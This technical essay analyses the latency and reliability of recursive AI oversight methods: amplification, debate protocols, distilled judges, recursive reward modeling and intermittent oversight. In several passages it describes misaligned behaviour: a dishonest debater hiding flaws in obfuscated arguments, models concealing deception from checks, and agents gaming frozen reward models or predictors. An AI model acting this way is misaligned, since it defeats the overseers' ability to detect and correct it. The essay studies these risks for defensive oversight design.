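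Token counts would have been a misleading measure of delay here. DeepSeek used fewer tokens at depth 2 than at depth 1 (20,100 against 25,200) but took almost four times as long. In one run on a harder task, it took 741.5 seconds to produce 11,715 tokens because it kept making calls, one after another, to check answers it already had.

More depth did not reliably improve accuracy. On a harder task that required sorting and counting many entries, Kimi K2 scored 86.6% without recursion, 60% at depth 1 and 55% at depth 2. DeepSeek rose from 0% without recursion to 42.1% at depth 1, then fell to 33.7% at depth 2. The 0% is misleading because Wang found that the model had worked out the answers but had not put them in the required format.

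Zhang and colleagues found that depth sometimes helped. On a task comparing pairs of entries, GPT-5 scored 43.9 with no further calls and 58.0, 65.5 and 76.0 at depths 1, 2 and 3. Qwen3-Coder made more programming errors, which spread to the calls below. On questions about software, it scored 66 with no further calls and only 44 at depth 3. These models date from 2025, and newer ones may make fewer such errors. An operator still has to test whether another level improves the verdict before accepting the added delay.

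### Wider and shallower trees

Removing levels is the simplest way to shorten the path. A review can reach 64 final pieces through three levels of four-way splits, two levels of eight-way splits or one 64-way split. If each split and each combination takes 10 seconds regardless of size, fewer levels are always faster. But reading 64 answers presumably takes longer than reading four. The table compares the fixed 10-second assumption with one in which splitting and combining each take 2.5 seconds per subquestion.

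| Shape of the tree | Path at 10 seconds per step | Path at 2.5 seconds per subquestion |
|---|---|---|
| Six levels, 2 subquestions each | 130 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Three levels, 4 subquestions each | 70 seconds | 70 seconds |
| Two levels, 8 subquestions each | 50 seconds | 90 seconds |
| One level, 64 subquestions | 30 seconds | 330 seconds |

The best shape therefore depends on how the time for a combination grows with the number of answers, which an operator can measure.

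A shallower tree can also leave each step too difficult. Ought (2020) tested this with claims about movie reviews. An expert read a review and made a claim that was either clearly true or false, then supported it with subclaims and quotations. Another expert added quotations that undermined the argument. Other people, who had not read the review, judged single steps. Their accuracy was 55% when they saw only the claim, 65% when they saw quotations for it and 69% when the argument also had subclaims.

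The experiment covered only about 50 claims. Ought saw the results before choosing the thresholds for accepting a step, and says the data do not show a significant difference between the two deeper versions. The individual mistakes are more informative. Of nine false claims the judges accepted under one setting, eight contained steps that were too complex. Of 12 true claims they rejected, six rested on evidence too indirect to fit into a small tree. For example, half a page of scenes may show that a critic liked a film even though no single sentence does.

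There is also a theoretical reason not to flatten every tree. *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning* (2026) proves that recursion can exponentially reduce the amount of text a model must hold at once, for any problem a computer can solve, given a suitable way to split it. The result concerns what a model can solve with limited memory, not how quickly, and it does not guarantee that the model will find a suitable split.

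### Making subquestions independent

Making subquestions independent of each other can save far more time than removing a level. In the example review, it reduces the delay from 1,060 seconds to 70 if there are enough workers.

Ought's movie experiment shows how judges can evaluate different parts of an argument in parallel. The judges who assessed the main claim had to assume that its subclaims were true, while other judges checked those subclaims. No judge had to wait for another's verdict, so a deeper argument required more judges but not necessarily more judging time, but the expert still had to build the whole argument first.

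Another method is to plan before splitting the question. In Ought's 2018 presentation, the first subquestion can be which approach to take, and the second can be what results from carrying it out. If the planning question has its own tree, the example review takes 120 seconds rather than 70. The extra 50 seconds are worthwhile if the plan removes dependencies at the levels below.

But some questions depend on one another even when the operator treats them as independent. *Breaking the Space Barrier and its Application to Language Model Inference* (2026) reports that when a small model wrote different branches of a nested list at the same time, it invented details in some branches that other branches were meant to decide. When it wrote a discussion thread, the model duplicated a reply and its output fell from 143 to 71 tokens a second. A different shortcut, which filled in several fields at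 once without using earlier fields to generate later ones, made the system 1.76 times as fast on 18 requests, with an agreement score of 0.94.

In a safety review, one branch might assume a server is reachable only from inside the company while another assumes it is public. Each answer could be right under its own assumption, but the combined verdict could still be wrong. An operator can reduce this risk by giving every branch the same list of established facts, or by adding a step that checks for contradictions. In the example review, a ten-second check before the last combination would lengthen the path from 70 to 80 seconds.

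### Caching and pruning

Ought proposed caching answers for reuse, so that a question would go to a new person only if no one had already handled an identical one in the same context. Christiano and colleagues reused the model's processing of a long text for all the questions about it, which made training about ten times as fast.

How much caching reduces delay depends on which steps it removes. If the example review already has 63 of its 64 final answers, caching saves 630 seconds of work. With unlimited workers it saves no time, because the branch with the missing answer still takes 70 seconds. With eight workers it does save time, and Graham's upper limit falls from 194 seconds to 115. The danger is that a stored answer may be out of date. A stored list of who can open a database is useless for a review if someone has since changed the permissions, and one wrong answer in the cache can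 make many verdicts wrong.

Pruning means leaving out questions that seem unlikely to change the verdict. Dropping one of the four main subquestions saves 260 seconds of work but leaves the critical path at 70 seconds. Dropping the lowest level shortens the path to 50 seconds, but the model must then answer broader questions directly.

Sometimes an operator can do without further model calls. *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty* (2026) describes a method in which a model writes several programs for examining a text and uses signs of its own uncertainty to improve them. The attempts run in parallel, so they take little longer than one. On questions about software, Qwen3-Coder scored 20 alone, 53.8 when it could write programs, and 59.8 when those programs could also call a model. The new method matched the 59.8 without such calls. In the tests on long texts, it could be both more accurate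 and faster than recursion.

Pruning can also happen while a review is running. Ought rejected a claim if any step of its argument failed, so a live review under that rule could stop at the first failure. It might reject a bad change in seconds, but it would need to complete every step to approve a good one. But the rule also lets a single mistaken judge cause a true claim to be rejected, and Ought's judges often disagreed. With the settings that gave 69% accuracy, they accepted only one of 25 false claims but rejected 14 of 24 true ones.

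## From rounds to delay in debate

A debate follows only one branch of the argument, so it can settle a question with far less work than amplification, but not necessarily sooner.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) give an example from code review in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*. One model proposes a large change to a program, and a second model looks for flaws in it. The reviewer claims that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The coder defends the function by tracing it step by step. The reviewer disputes one step, a call to a library, saying that the library behaves differently. The coder cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the production system runs another version. A human judge can now settle the dispute by checking a version number, without reading the rest of the change.

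If each of the five statements takes 10 seconds and the judge's check takes 30, the verdict arrives after 80 seconds. Adding machines would not shorten the delay, because the reviewer had to see the trace before disputing the library call.

### Following one branch

One branch is enough if the debaters choose it well. When Alice's answer is wrong, at least one claim she makes to support it must also be wrong, and Bob wins by steering the debate to that claim.

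Irving and colleagues illustrate this with prime numbers. Suppose Alice states how many primes there are below 2²⁰ (about a million) and how many are in each half of that range. If her total is wrong, her count for at least one half is wrong too, and Bob names that half. Alice then splits that half in the same way. After 20 halvings, a single number remains, and the judge checks whether it is prime.

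The judge ignores the other million numbers, but the debaters must make 40 moves one after another, which takes 200 seconds at five seconds a move. Alice could instead cut each range into 32 parts, which would reduce the debate to four rounds because 32⁴ = 2²⁰. She would have to state 32 counts in each round, so this is faster only if each new round takes less than five times as long as an original one.

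The same approach shortens a debate about a long chain of reasoning. In each round, Alice states what she had concluded by the halfway point of the remaining steps, and Bob chooses which half to dispute. A chain of 1,000 steps then takes about ten rounds.

Suppose we turn the example review into a debate. At each of the three levels, Alice takes 10 seconds to write four subquestions with her answers, and Bob takes 10 seconds to choose one. The judge then takes 10 seconds to check the final piece. The debate takes 70 seconds, the same as amplification's critical path, but involves 70 seconds of total work instead of 1,060. Compared with amplification, debate would cut the wait for a verdict from almost 18 minutes to just over a minute for an operator with one machine, but would save no time for an operator with 64.

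Debate can skip the other work only because Alice already knows the answers to her subquestions and Bob knows which one is wrong, whereas amplification requires neither kind of knowledge.

Irving and colleagues also describe a version in which both debaters speak at the same time. Ten statements then take five turns instead of ten, but a reply still has to wait for the next turn. Some debates end before the limit because one side sees no reply that could change the judge's mind and resigns. Delays can also add up across debates. If an agent must take ten actions and each depends on the result of the last, it needs ten debates in a row, which would take almost 12 minutes at 70 seconds each.

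### The judge's time and the debaters' time

The delay of a debate has two parts:

delay ≈ number of turns × time per turn + judging time.

*Debate is efficient with your time*, by Brown-Cohen and colleagues, concerns the judge's part. They define debate query complexity as the smallest number of bits a judge must read, from the question and the transcript together, in a debate that the honest side can always win. They prove two upper bounds on this number for questions that a circuit can answer. A circuit is a network of gates, each of which computes one bit from two others. Its size is the number of gates, and its depth is the length of the longest chain of gates from an input to the output.

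For a circuit of any depth, depth + 1 queries are enough if the debaters together trace a path from the output back to a single input bit. Suppose Alice claims the final output is 0 and Bob claims it is 1. If the last gate is an AND gate, which outputs 1 only when both its inputs are 1, Alice must point to an input that is 0. If that input comes from an OR gate, which outputs 1 when either of its inputs is 1, Bob must point to an input that is 1. They continue until they reach one bit of the original question. The judge reads all the pointers and looks up that bit.

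The other bound, log₂(size) + 3 queries, comes from a protocol called cross-examination. Alice writes down the value of every gate. Bob either accepts the list or points to a gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs. The judge reads Bob's pointer, which takes log₂(size) bits, and then the values of that gate and its inputs, which take three more.

The example computation has 2²⁰ gates and a depth of 40. The times in the table are illustrative, with two seconds for each move down the circuit and 20 milliseconds for each value on Alice's list.

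| | Walking down the circuit | Cross-examination |
|---|---|---|
| Bits the judge reads | 41 | 23 |
| What the debaters write | 40 pointers, in turn | 1,048,576 values, then one pointer |
| Time for the debaters' main task | 80 seconds | 5.8 hours |

Cross-examination saves the judge 18 bits but delays the verdict by more than five hours, so a small number of queries doesn't guarantee a quick verdict.

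Alice could shorten the wait by splitting her list among copies of herself. If 1,000 copies already knew the values, each would write about 1,049 of them in 21 seconds. If they had to compute the values first, they would need to work through the 40 levels in order, because each gate depends on the gates below it. Bob could split his checking too, since each check involves only three values. With enough machines, cross-examination might be the faster protocol, because it has only two turns.

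Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that if the judge needs ℓ queries, the debaters never need more than 2^ℓ rounds. This general limit is very loose, at about 8.4 million rounds for 23 queries. The proofs also assume debaters with unlimited computing power, and the paper leaves open whether debates between real language models need as few queries.

Saving the judge's time matters most when the judge is a person. If that person needs ten minutes to understand the disputed point, the 80-second walk down the circuit is a small part of the delay, and faster debaters would hardly help.

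### Flaws that nobody can find

So far, Bob has always known which piece of Alice's argument was wrong. In the problem of obfuscated arguments, which Barnes and Christiano describe in *Debate update*, he does not. A dishonest Alice breaks an easy question into pieces that are very hard to judge. Both debaters may know that the argument contains a flaw, but neither can find it. If Alice splits the question into 99 parts at each of three levels and hides one false part at each, Bob has a 1 in 970,299 chance of reaching the flaw by guessing. A longer debate does not solve this, because he would have to guess correctly at every further level too.

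One solution is to give up recursion. In doubly-efficient debate, the 2023 proposal, the debaters write out the whole argument in a form that a person could judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues explain that, for the code change, the coder would need to document every piece of code thoroughly enough to answer any plausible criticism in advance. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* points out that such an argument can be far too long for a model to produce, even if the model's own computation was short. The judge may have to answer only one question, but the debaters must first go through the entire tree.

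Prover-estimator debate keeps the recursion and changes Bob's task. Alice, the prover, splits her claim into subclaims. Bob, the estimator, estimates the probability that each is true. Alice must then choose a subclaim and say whether his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that subclaim. If neither can locate the flaw, Bob can assign low probabilities and Alice cannot show which one is unreasonable, so Bob wins.

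Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice using computation comparable to hers. The July 2026 version of the paper corrects an error in the main theorem. An honest Alice can win only if her argument is stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of the subclaims don't greatly change the conclusion. The protocol rejects correct arguments if every efficient way of splitting them into subclaims is unstable. An operator who uses it as a live check would therefore block some good actions. The debaters would also still have to take turns at every level.

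### Checking a random branch

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) proposed a simpler protocol for the same class of problems. Bob picks a subclaim at random, so he doesn't have to know which one is false.

Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers are correct and support it. Alice says that 66 of them do. If the claim is actually false, at most 49 do, so she is wrong about at least 17 of her 66 papers. Bob has at least a 1 in 4 chance of picking one of those. But if Alice says that only 50 papers support the claim, a single error could overturn her conclusion, and Bob's chance of finding it may be 1 in 50. The protocol lets Bob object that an argument is too sensitive to small errors, and Alice then loses immediately.

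Li and colleagues measure this sensitivity by having Bob give each subclaim a weight. If reversing a set of Alice's answers would flip her conclusion, the weights of those subclaims must add up to at least 1. The sensitivity of the split is the smallest possible total of all the weights, and ρ is the highest sensitivity the protocol allows. (This is not the ρ in Christiano's low-stakes bound, which was the harm from one bad decision.) With 66 supporting papers, Bob can give each a weight of 1/17, for a total of about 3.9.

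Bob then picks a subclaim with probability proportional to its weight. If Alice's conclusion is false, correcting her wrong answers would flip it, so those answers have a combined weight of at least 1. Bob therefore picks a wrong answer with probability at least 1/ρ. The debate continues on that subclaim, and the judge checks the final one. Over d levels, a single run catches a lie with probability at least ρ^−d.

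For ρ = 4 and d = 3, this is 1 in 64. The chance that N independent runs all miss the lie is therefore at most (63/64)^N, which first falls below 5% at N = 191. The table gives the number of runs Bob needs at other depths, with 99 parts in each split.

| Depth | Chance that one run catches a lie | Runs for 95% detection | Final pieces in the full tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 4 | 11 | 99 |
| 2 | 1 in 16 | 47 | 9,801 |
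| 3 | 1 in 64 | 191 | 970,299 |
| 4 | 1 in 256 | 766 | 96,059,601 |

The protocol requires far less work than checking the whole tree, but each further level still multiplies the number of runs by about four. It also depends on arguments with a wide margin. If only 50 of 99 papers supported Alice at every level, ρ would be 50, and a depth of 3 would require about 374,000 runs.

Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do much better under their assumptions. If every split has a sensitivity of at least ρ, any protocol that errs with probability at most ε needs at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgments. For ρ = 4, d = 3 and an error rate of 5%, the minimum is 58. That includes any judgments Bob needs to find the flaw.

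This lower bound assumes that human judgment is a black box, meaning that a protocol can ask for a judgment but cannot examine how the person reached it. It also assumes that the final questions are all different. Some mathematical proof systems avoid similar limits by using the inner structure of what they consult. Li and colleagues consider it implausible that anyone could "read the code" of human judgment in this way, but they think a weaker relaxation of the black-box assumption might help.

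### Running the checks in parallel

The 191 runs can happen in parallel. Li and colleagues do not discuss this, but Bob samples afresh in each run, and no run in the protocol needs the result of another. The calculation of 191 still applies if the operator gives each copy of Bob its own random choices and prevents the copies of Alice from seeing the other runs.

If each move takes 10 seconds, and so does the final check, one run of depth 3 takes 70 seconds. If 191 runs take place at the same time, the verdict still takes 70 seconds, but the runs take 13,370 seconds of work in total, or about 3.7 hours. Doing the runs one after another would delay the verdict by about 3.7 hours.

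But every run ends with a judgment. If a person needs a minute per judgment, one judge would spend more than three hours on the 191 final pieces, and 20 judges would need ten minutes. The judges can stop as soon as they catch a lie in one run, since an honest Alice never loses a run if the judge is always right. But they have to complete every run to approve her answer.

Real judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly rejects a true piece 1% of the time, and the errors are independent, an honest Alice has an 85% chance of losing at least one of 191 runs. The operator could have a second judge review each rejection, which would add a minute to the delay but prevent most false alarms.

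### How much another round improves the answer

The closest evidence on live checks comes from *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026). A strong model answered a programming or logic problem, a critic running on the same model agreed or disagreed with the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. For three of the five model pairs, the judge scored 7 to 16 points higher than when it read only what the answering model wrote. The score gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

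On those three pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals in 94% to 99% of cases. An operator could have skipped the rebuttals to save time, with little effect on the verdicts.

An example in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a post by the same researchers (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal), suggests why. A program had to construct a tree with n nodes whose subtree sizes added up to s. It treated the task as impossible only when s was less than n, but the smallest possible sum is 2n − 1. Without a critic, the judge went through the sample cases and accepted the program. The critic pointed out the true minimum and gave a failing case, n = 3 and s = 3, which the judge worked through before rejecting the program. Another exchange would only have taken more time, because the judge already had enough information to decide.

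With the other two pairs, debate did not help. The critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers, and the judge often summarized the criticism instead of checking it. In one case the critic correctly said that a program failed at n = 0, and the judge dismissed the objection by citing a special case that the code did not contain. Elasky and colleagues tested only problems with checkable answers and did not report the delay in seconds.

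A rebuttal may be more useful when the judge is very weak. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems with a weaker model as the judge. In preliminary tests, letting a solution's author rebut the critic did not help. But when the researchers stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited it to fewer than 50 words, its verdicts stayed more reliable during training with the rebuttal than without it. They were still less reliable than those of a judge that could reason and heard no rebuttal. An operator with a few spare seconds might therefore do better to let the judge reason than to add a rebuttal.

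Kenton and colleagues also limited critiques to between 50 and 150 words. Without a limit, critics wrote longer and longer critiques and won on almost every problem, because the judge favored long answers. A word limit also makes the delay more predictable. At 20 milliseconds per token, 150 words take roughly four seconds to write, and the debaters' private reasoning adds to that time.

Huang and Caragea (2025), in *MADIAVE*, measured the delay of an extra round directly, though not for oversight. Two copies of a model looked at a product's picture and description and inferred an attribute such as its shape or material. In the second round, each copy read the other's answer and reconsidered its own. No judge took part. The models, mostly from 2024, produced these results on 1,610 products:

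| Model | One round | Two rounds | Gain in accuracy | Gain per added second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3.5-Vision | 3.29 s | 6.84 s | 4.61 points | 1.30 |
| Qwen-2.5-VL-7B | 2.32 s | 6.08 s | 4.47 points | 1.19 |
| GPT-4o | 3.72 s | 7.95 s | 1.74 points | 0.41 |
| Llama-3.2-11B-Vision | 4.32 s | 8.96 s | 1.38 points | 0.30 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7.16 s | 12.77 s | 0.99 points | 0.18 |
| o1 | 8.73 s | 19.21 s | 1.25 points | 0.12 |

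The second round made the answers take 1.8 to 2.6 times as long. Further rounds did not help GPT-4o, whose accuracy was 87.42% after two rounds, 87.39% after three and 86.83% after five.

Voting can achieve some of the same gain with less delay. When Huang and Caragea took a majority vote among ten independent GPT-4o answers, accuracy rose from 85.68% to 86.69%, more than half the improvement from the second round. The ten answers could all run at the same time, so the vote could take little longer than the slowest answer. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (2026) used 23 small models to compare debate with a vote among nine answers. Debate was no more accurate than voting and generated about the same number of tokens, but it took 1.61 times as long on average because the models kept rereading a growing transcript. These times are for batches of problems on one workstation, so they measure throughput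 rather than the delay for a single answer.

Adding debaters to a round increases the total work but need not lengthen the critical path. *M3MAD-Bench* (2026) found little benefit from more rounds, but going from two debaters to six raised accuracy on a set of mathematics problems from 53.4% to 56.6%. Huang and Caragea, however, found that three to five debaters did worse than two on their task.

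Later rounds did improve accuracy in other experiments. *WISE* (2025) reports that accuracy with its strongest combination of models rose from nearly 55% after the first round to about 65% after the third. In *From Soliloquy to Agora* (2026), where models turn descriptions of planning problems into mathematics, the first round of debate raised accuracy on one benchmark from 54.1% to 79.3%. Accuracy on a benchmark of industrial problems kept rising through round three, but extra rounds could reduce accuracy on simpler ones.

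Discussion can also remove disagreement, which is a useful warning sign. In *Unanimity Without Persuasion* (2026), a panel of models voted on whether answers were correct. With six judges, the panel was unanimous on 55.4% of answers before debating and on 95.3% after one round, but its accuracy hardly changed. Most of the shift also occurred when the models reconsidered their votes without seeing anyone else's. An operator who uses disagreement to identify cases that need more time should record the votes before any discussion, when they are also quickest to collect.

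### When another round is worth its time

Another round is worth considering if the judge cannot yet check the point in dispute and the verdict would still arrive before the deadline. If the judge already has a specific objection to check, the time is better spent checking it.

We can estimate the benefit from measurements like Huang and Caragea's. The second round with GPT-4o took 4.23 seconds and prevented 1.74 errors per 100 answers. If an error costs $1,000, the round saves $17.40 on average, so it is worthwhile if waiting costs less than about $4.11 a second. The online shop that loses $1,000 a minute to a faulty release is losing nearly $17 a second, so it should decide after one round. If an error would cost the shop $10,000, it should wait for the second round.

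Averages like these come from debates in which models discuss a whole answer, and they may not apply to recursive debate, where each round narrows the question. In the code review example, a judge who stopped one statement early would have seen documentation that appeared to clear the coder. The final statement, about the production version, reversed the verdict. The earlier rounds mattered mainly because they led to it, so a deadline that ends such a debate midway can waste most of the time spent.

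To find out how many rounds a kind of decision needs, an operator can run debates on past cases with known outcomes, time each round and ask for the judge's opinion after every statement. If late statements often correct the verdict, the debate needs its full length, and the operator has to make the turns faster or start the review earlier. Irving and colleagues suggest a similar test of whether debate works at all. Debate fails this test if each new statement still swings the judge to the other side at the end.

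## Moving the delay into training

A debate that needs its full length can still meet a deadline if it starts early enough. With training, the slow review happens weeks in advance, on similar cases, and a model learns from the verdicts. When the real case arrives, the model answers in one pass, without splitting the question or running a debate. If a trained model could answer the example review's main question directly, the delay would fall from 70 seconds to 10 and the work from 1,060 seconds to 10.

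Moving the delay into training is the best reply to the worry that recursive oversight is too slow to use. It works only if the trained model's quick verdicts stay close to those of the slow recursive process, and if the model is ready before anyone needs it.

### The amplification loop

Christiano and colleagues run four processes at the same time:

1. An expert answers questions with help from the learner (the model in training), and the software records every subquestion and answer.
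2. Another model, the human predictor, trains on these records until it can choose subquestions and combine answers as the expert would.
3. The predictor takes the expert's place and works through many more questions with the learner's help. This produces amplified answers.
4. The learner trains on those questions and answers, so that it gives the amplified answer directly.

Each training example contains only one split, so nobody waits for a whole tree. At first the learner answers at random and its help is useless, but the expert can answer the easiest questions alone, and the learner copies those answers. It can then help with questions one level harder. Depth still adds delay, because the learner has to master one level before it can help with the next, but the delay occurs once, during training, instead of on every question.

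*AlphaGo Zero and capability amplification*, a 2017 post by Christiano, compares this loop to a program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Before each move, AlphaGo Zero runs 1,600 steps of search, guided by one function that suggests moves and another that predicts the winner. The first function learns to predict which move the search will choose, so that it can pick good moves without searching. As its suggestions improve, the search improves too, which gives the function better moves to learn from.

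The analogy has two weak points as a reply about delay. First, AlphaGo Zero still searches before every move instead of playing its quick suggestions, and the 2017 version of amplification likewise uses the slower process to choose actions. Second, every game of Go has a winner, even if both sides play badly, so a bad habit eventually leads to a loss, while a judgment about access controls may never get such a test. One reply under the post agrees that AlphaGo Zero is better grounded in this sense and cites this as part of the motivation for experiments on amplification.

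### The 2018 experiments

The experiments tested whether the loop would work without correct answers to learn from. The table shows how the expert, a hand-coded algorithm, split each of the five tasks (slightly simplified), and how many times it had to be consulted during training.

| Task | How the expert splits it | Calls to the expert |
|---|---|---|
| Find where an item ends up after k identical shuffles | Follow half the shuffles, then the other half | 7,000 |
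| Find a variable's value in a list of linked definitions | Find the two values it depends on, then combine them | 6,000 |
| Find the label of a group of connected points | Find a point on the way to the labeled one, then ask for its label | 20,000 |
| Find the distance between two points in a graph | Find the first step, then the distance from there | 24,000 |
| Add up all values that match a pattern | Fill in the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the results | 10,000 |

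The shuffling task shows how distillation can save time. To follow 32 shuffles, a full recursive process needs 32 sequential lookups. Each lookup starts where the last one ended, so parallel hardware can't shorten the chain. The trained learner answers without looking up any of the intermediate positions.

With amplification, the learner mastered all five tasks in modestly more training steps than ordinary supervised learning took. Producing the amplified answers doubled the computation per question, but a parallel worker did this without lengthening the run. Each answer took between three and ten calls to the learner and the predictor. The learner then trained on each answer about ten times, so producing the data took about as much computation as learning from it. Supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, far more than the number of calls amplification made to the expert.

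These were toy tasks with obvious ways to split them, and Christiano and colleagues expect realistic ones to need many more examples.

Later projects have tried parts of the loop on language. OpenAI's book project trained a model on people's judgments of individual summaries, but still ran the whole tree for each new book. Kenton and colleagues trained a model on verdicts from a judge that was shown criticism of the model's solutions. Neither project trained a model to replace a deep tree of human reasoning.

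The distillation step has worked well for a wide, shallow review. In *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025) combined the scores of more than 30 models that checked answers to difficult questions, then trained one small model, with 400 million parameters, to predict the combined score. This model kept about 98% of the ensemble's performance. For 100 candidate answers to a science question, the computation fell by about 97%, from 35.35 to 1.01 exaFLOPs (billions of billions of operations). The paper also reports a reduction of 99.97%, perhaps because only some of its figures include the computation used to write the answers.

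The actual time saving could be much smaller than either percentage. The 30 checks did not depend on one another, so an operator with enough machines could have run them all at once. The small model also answered questions from the same collection it had trained on, so its results are weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar kind of question.

### Training one overseer after another

Recursive reward modeling also moves the delay into training, but its levels can form a long chain. Leike and colleagues give the example of an agent that runs experiments and writes a research paper. People evaluate the paper with help from another agent, which checks whether the experiments were done correctly and reported accurately. That second agent has to be trained first, perhaps with help from a still simpler one.

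Let t be the time to collect evaluations for one agent, train it and test it, and let K be the number of agents. If each agent must be finished before it can help with the next, the total preparation time is

P = K × t.

If four agents take four weeks each (invented figures), preparation takes 16 weeks. Hiring more people to give feedback shortens each level, but the levels still have to happen one after another.

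The levels can overlap if an unfinished agent is already useful. If each agent can start helping after a time s, then

P = (K − 1) × s + t.

With s equal to one week, the same four agents take seven weeks. Leike and colleagues suggest that training the agents jointly may also work better in practice, because each agent then learns from the kinds of cases it will meet. But people may rely on bad advice from a half-trained helper and have to redo their evaluations. In this example, overlapping is still faster if the rework adds less than three weeks to each of the upper three levels.

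The same chain affects how long corrections take. If testers find a fault in the top agent, replacing it may take only four weeks. But if the fault is in the bottom agent, every agent above it has learned from evaluations it helped produce, and retraining the agents in order could take the full 16 weeks.

Leike and colleagues leave open whether small mistakes at one level lead to larger ones at the next. Suppose an agent gets 99% of the simplest questions right, and each answer above them is right only if all four answers below it are right. If the mistakes are independent and nobody catches them, 96% of answers are right one level up, 85% two levels up, and 53% at the top of a tree of depth 3. Checks along the way can slow this decline. In the 2018 graph task, for example, the expert checked whether a suggested first step was next to the starting point, and returned a question mark if it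 was not.

Training models on other models' judgments carries a related danger, which *When AI Reviews Train AI Reviewers* (2026) calls "scientific-judgment collapse". In the paper's experiment, a model first learned to review scientific papers from official conference reviews. Its successors then trained on varying shares of model-written reviews.

### When outcomes take years to appear

Some evaluations cannot start until real-world results are available. Christiano and colleagues discuss choosing between two designs for a public transit system, where each new piece of evidence about long-term results takes ten years to arrive.

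If D is the wait for an outcome and every agent in a sequential chain needs its own, preparation takes

P = K × (t + D).

For the four agents above, this is a little over 40 years. If only the top agent needs a real outcome, it is ten years and 16 weeks. Records of older transit systems could remove the wait, but they may not apply to a new design.

Amplification avoids the wait by splitting the question into parts that people can judge now, such as construction cost, the routes each design serves and how often the system is likely to break down. The verdict then depends on forecasts. If one is wrong, the model learns the mistake ten years before the evidence against it appears.

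AI research has the same problem, with shorter delays. To find out whether an idea for improving a language model works, researchers normally have to train the model. *Language Models Learn to Improve Language Models* (2026) replaces this test with a prediction from another language model, which is given records of real experiments. Judging a proposal then takes one model call instead of a training run. But the predictor is frozen, so an agent that trains against it for long enough could learn to propose ideas that get high predictions but don't work. Running some of the real experiments would reveal this.

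### Where distilled overseers fall short

A distilled overseer can be wrong on new cases, and the model it judges keeps producing them. *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges* (Singh, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trained judges on answers from older, weaker models and tested them on answers from newer, stronger ones. On olympiad-style mathematics, every judge was less accurate on the newer answers, with all three training methods. Outdated training was at least part of the cause, because judges trained on the newer answers did better on them. Subtler mistakes by the stronger models could also explain part of the drop. The judges also did worse on questions they had not seen in training.

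Collecting more labels on the agent's earlier outputs does not solve the problem. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that a reward model learns to approximate people's preferences over the outputs the agent was producing when they gave feedback. As training changes those outputs, the approximation can mislead the agent, even if the original feedback was unlimited. In one of the frozen-model experiments that Leike and colleagues describe, an Atari agent's predicted score kept rising while its actual score plummeted.

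Researchers are therefore moving toward updating the reward model and the agent together, according to *The Flip Side of RLHF* (2026). Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) compared several schedules in *Efficient Exploration at Scale*. An offline method collected 200,000 choices between pairs of answers before any training. A periodic method retrained both models from scratch after every 25,600 choices. Shorter periods give better results but require more rounds of training. An online method avoided this repeated retraining by making small updates after every 64 choices. When it also chose which pairs to ask about, it matched the offline result with fewer than 20,000 choices.

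Another AI model simulated the human choices, so the experiment didn't measure how long people would take. If each choice took a person one minute, the 200,000 offline choices would take 3,333 hours of work and the 20,000 online choices would take 333. But the online batches of 64 must run one after another, because each uses answers from the newly updated model. Even with 64 people working at once, the 313 batches would take at least 5.2 hours, plus the time for the updates. The offline choices can all be made in parallel, but finishing them in 5.2 hours would take about 640 people.

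Distillation also loses the step-by-step record. Christiano and colleagues discard the tree after training and expect the learner to reach its answers in some other way. This can be an advantage, since considering a problem whole is often more efficient than dividing it up. But if the full example review gives a bad verdict, an investigator can search its 84 subanswers for the mistake. With a distilled model, the investigator has only the verdict, and any reasons the model gives afterwards may not be the ones that produced it.

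An operator can preserve some evidence by keeping the reviews the model trained on. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) recommends saving each version of the scoring rules and, where possible, any criteria a judging model writes for itself. It also recommends watching for disagreement between judges and for outputs that score unusually high but have little independent support.

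### Intermittent oversight and competitiveness

The learner may develop dangerous behavior during training. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (Hubinger, 2020) analyzes a version of amplification that checks for this whenever the target model changes. The target model is the one whose amplified answers the learner imitates. A person helped by an earlier version of the model examines the new one with tools that reveal its internal workings and with inputs designed to provoke bad behavior. Hubinger calls this intermittent oversight.

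The checks have to be frequent enough to catch deception as soon as it starts, because a deceptive model might begin to hide the signs. The schedule ensures that the overseer is at least as strong as any target the learner has imitated. But the learner may become stronger than its targets, and even a model weaker than the overseer might hide something if concealment is easier than detection.

Suppose the target changes 20 times in a 30-day training run and each check takes six hours. If training stops for every check, the run takes five days longer. If training continues during the checks, they add almost no delay, but a failed check wastes at least six hours of training. Hubinger also considers training the model directly on the overseer's assessment, which removes the gaps between checks but requires much more frequent oversight.

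A safe method may go unused if it is so slow that its developers fall behind. Hubinger calls a method training competitive if a team with a reasonable lead can use it without losing that lead. If the four levels of recursive reward modeling add to ordinary development time, a team with a 12-week lead could stay ahead using the seven-week version but not the 16-week one. Intermittent oversight can also fail to be training competitive if the models are too hard to inspect, because they may never pass the check.

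A system is performance competitive if, once finished, it can do what people want from it. Distillation helps with this because few customers will wait for a tree of model calls if a rival answers at once. However, a commenter on Christiano's post doubts that distillation can be both safe and competitive, because unrestricted training will probably produce stronger models than training restricted to methods people trust. The commenter guessed that there was a 5% chance that an aligned system would take at most twice as long to build, and a 60% chance that it would take at most 100 times as long. Others in the same discussion were more optimistic.

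### What to distill and what to keep live

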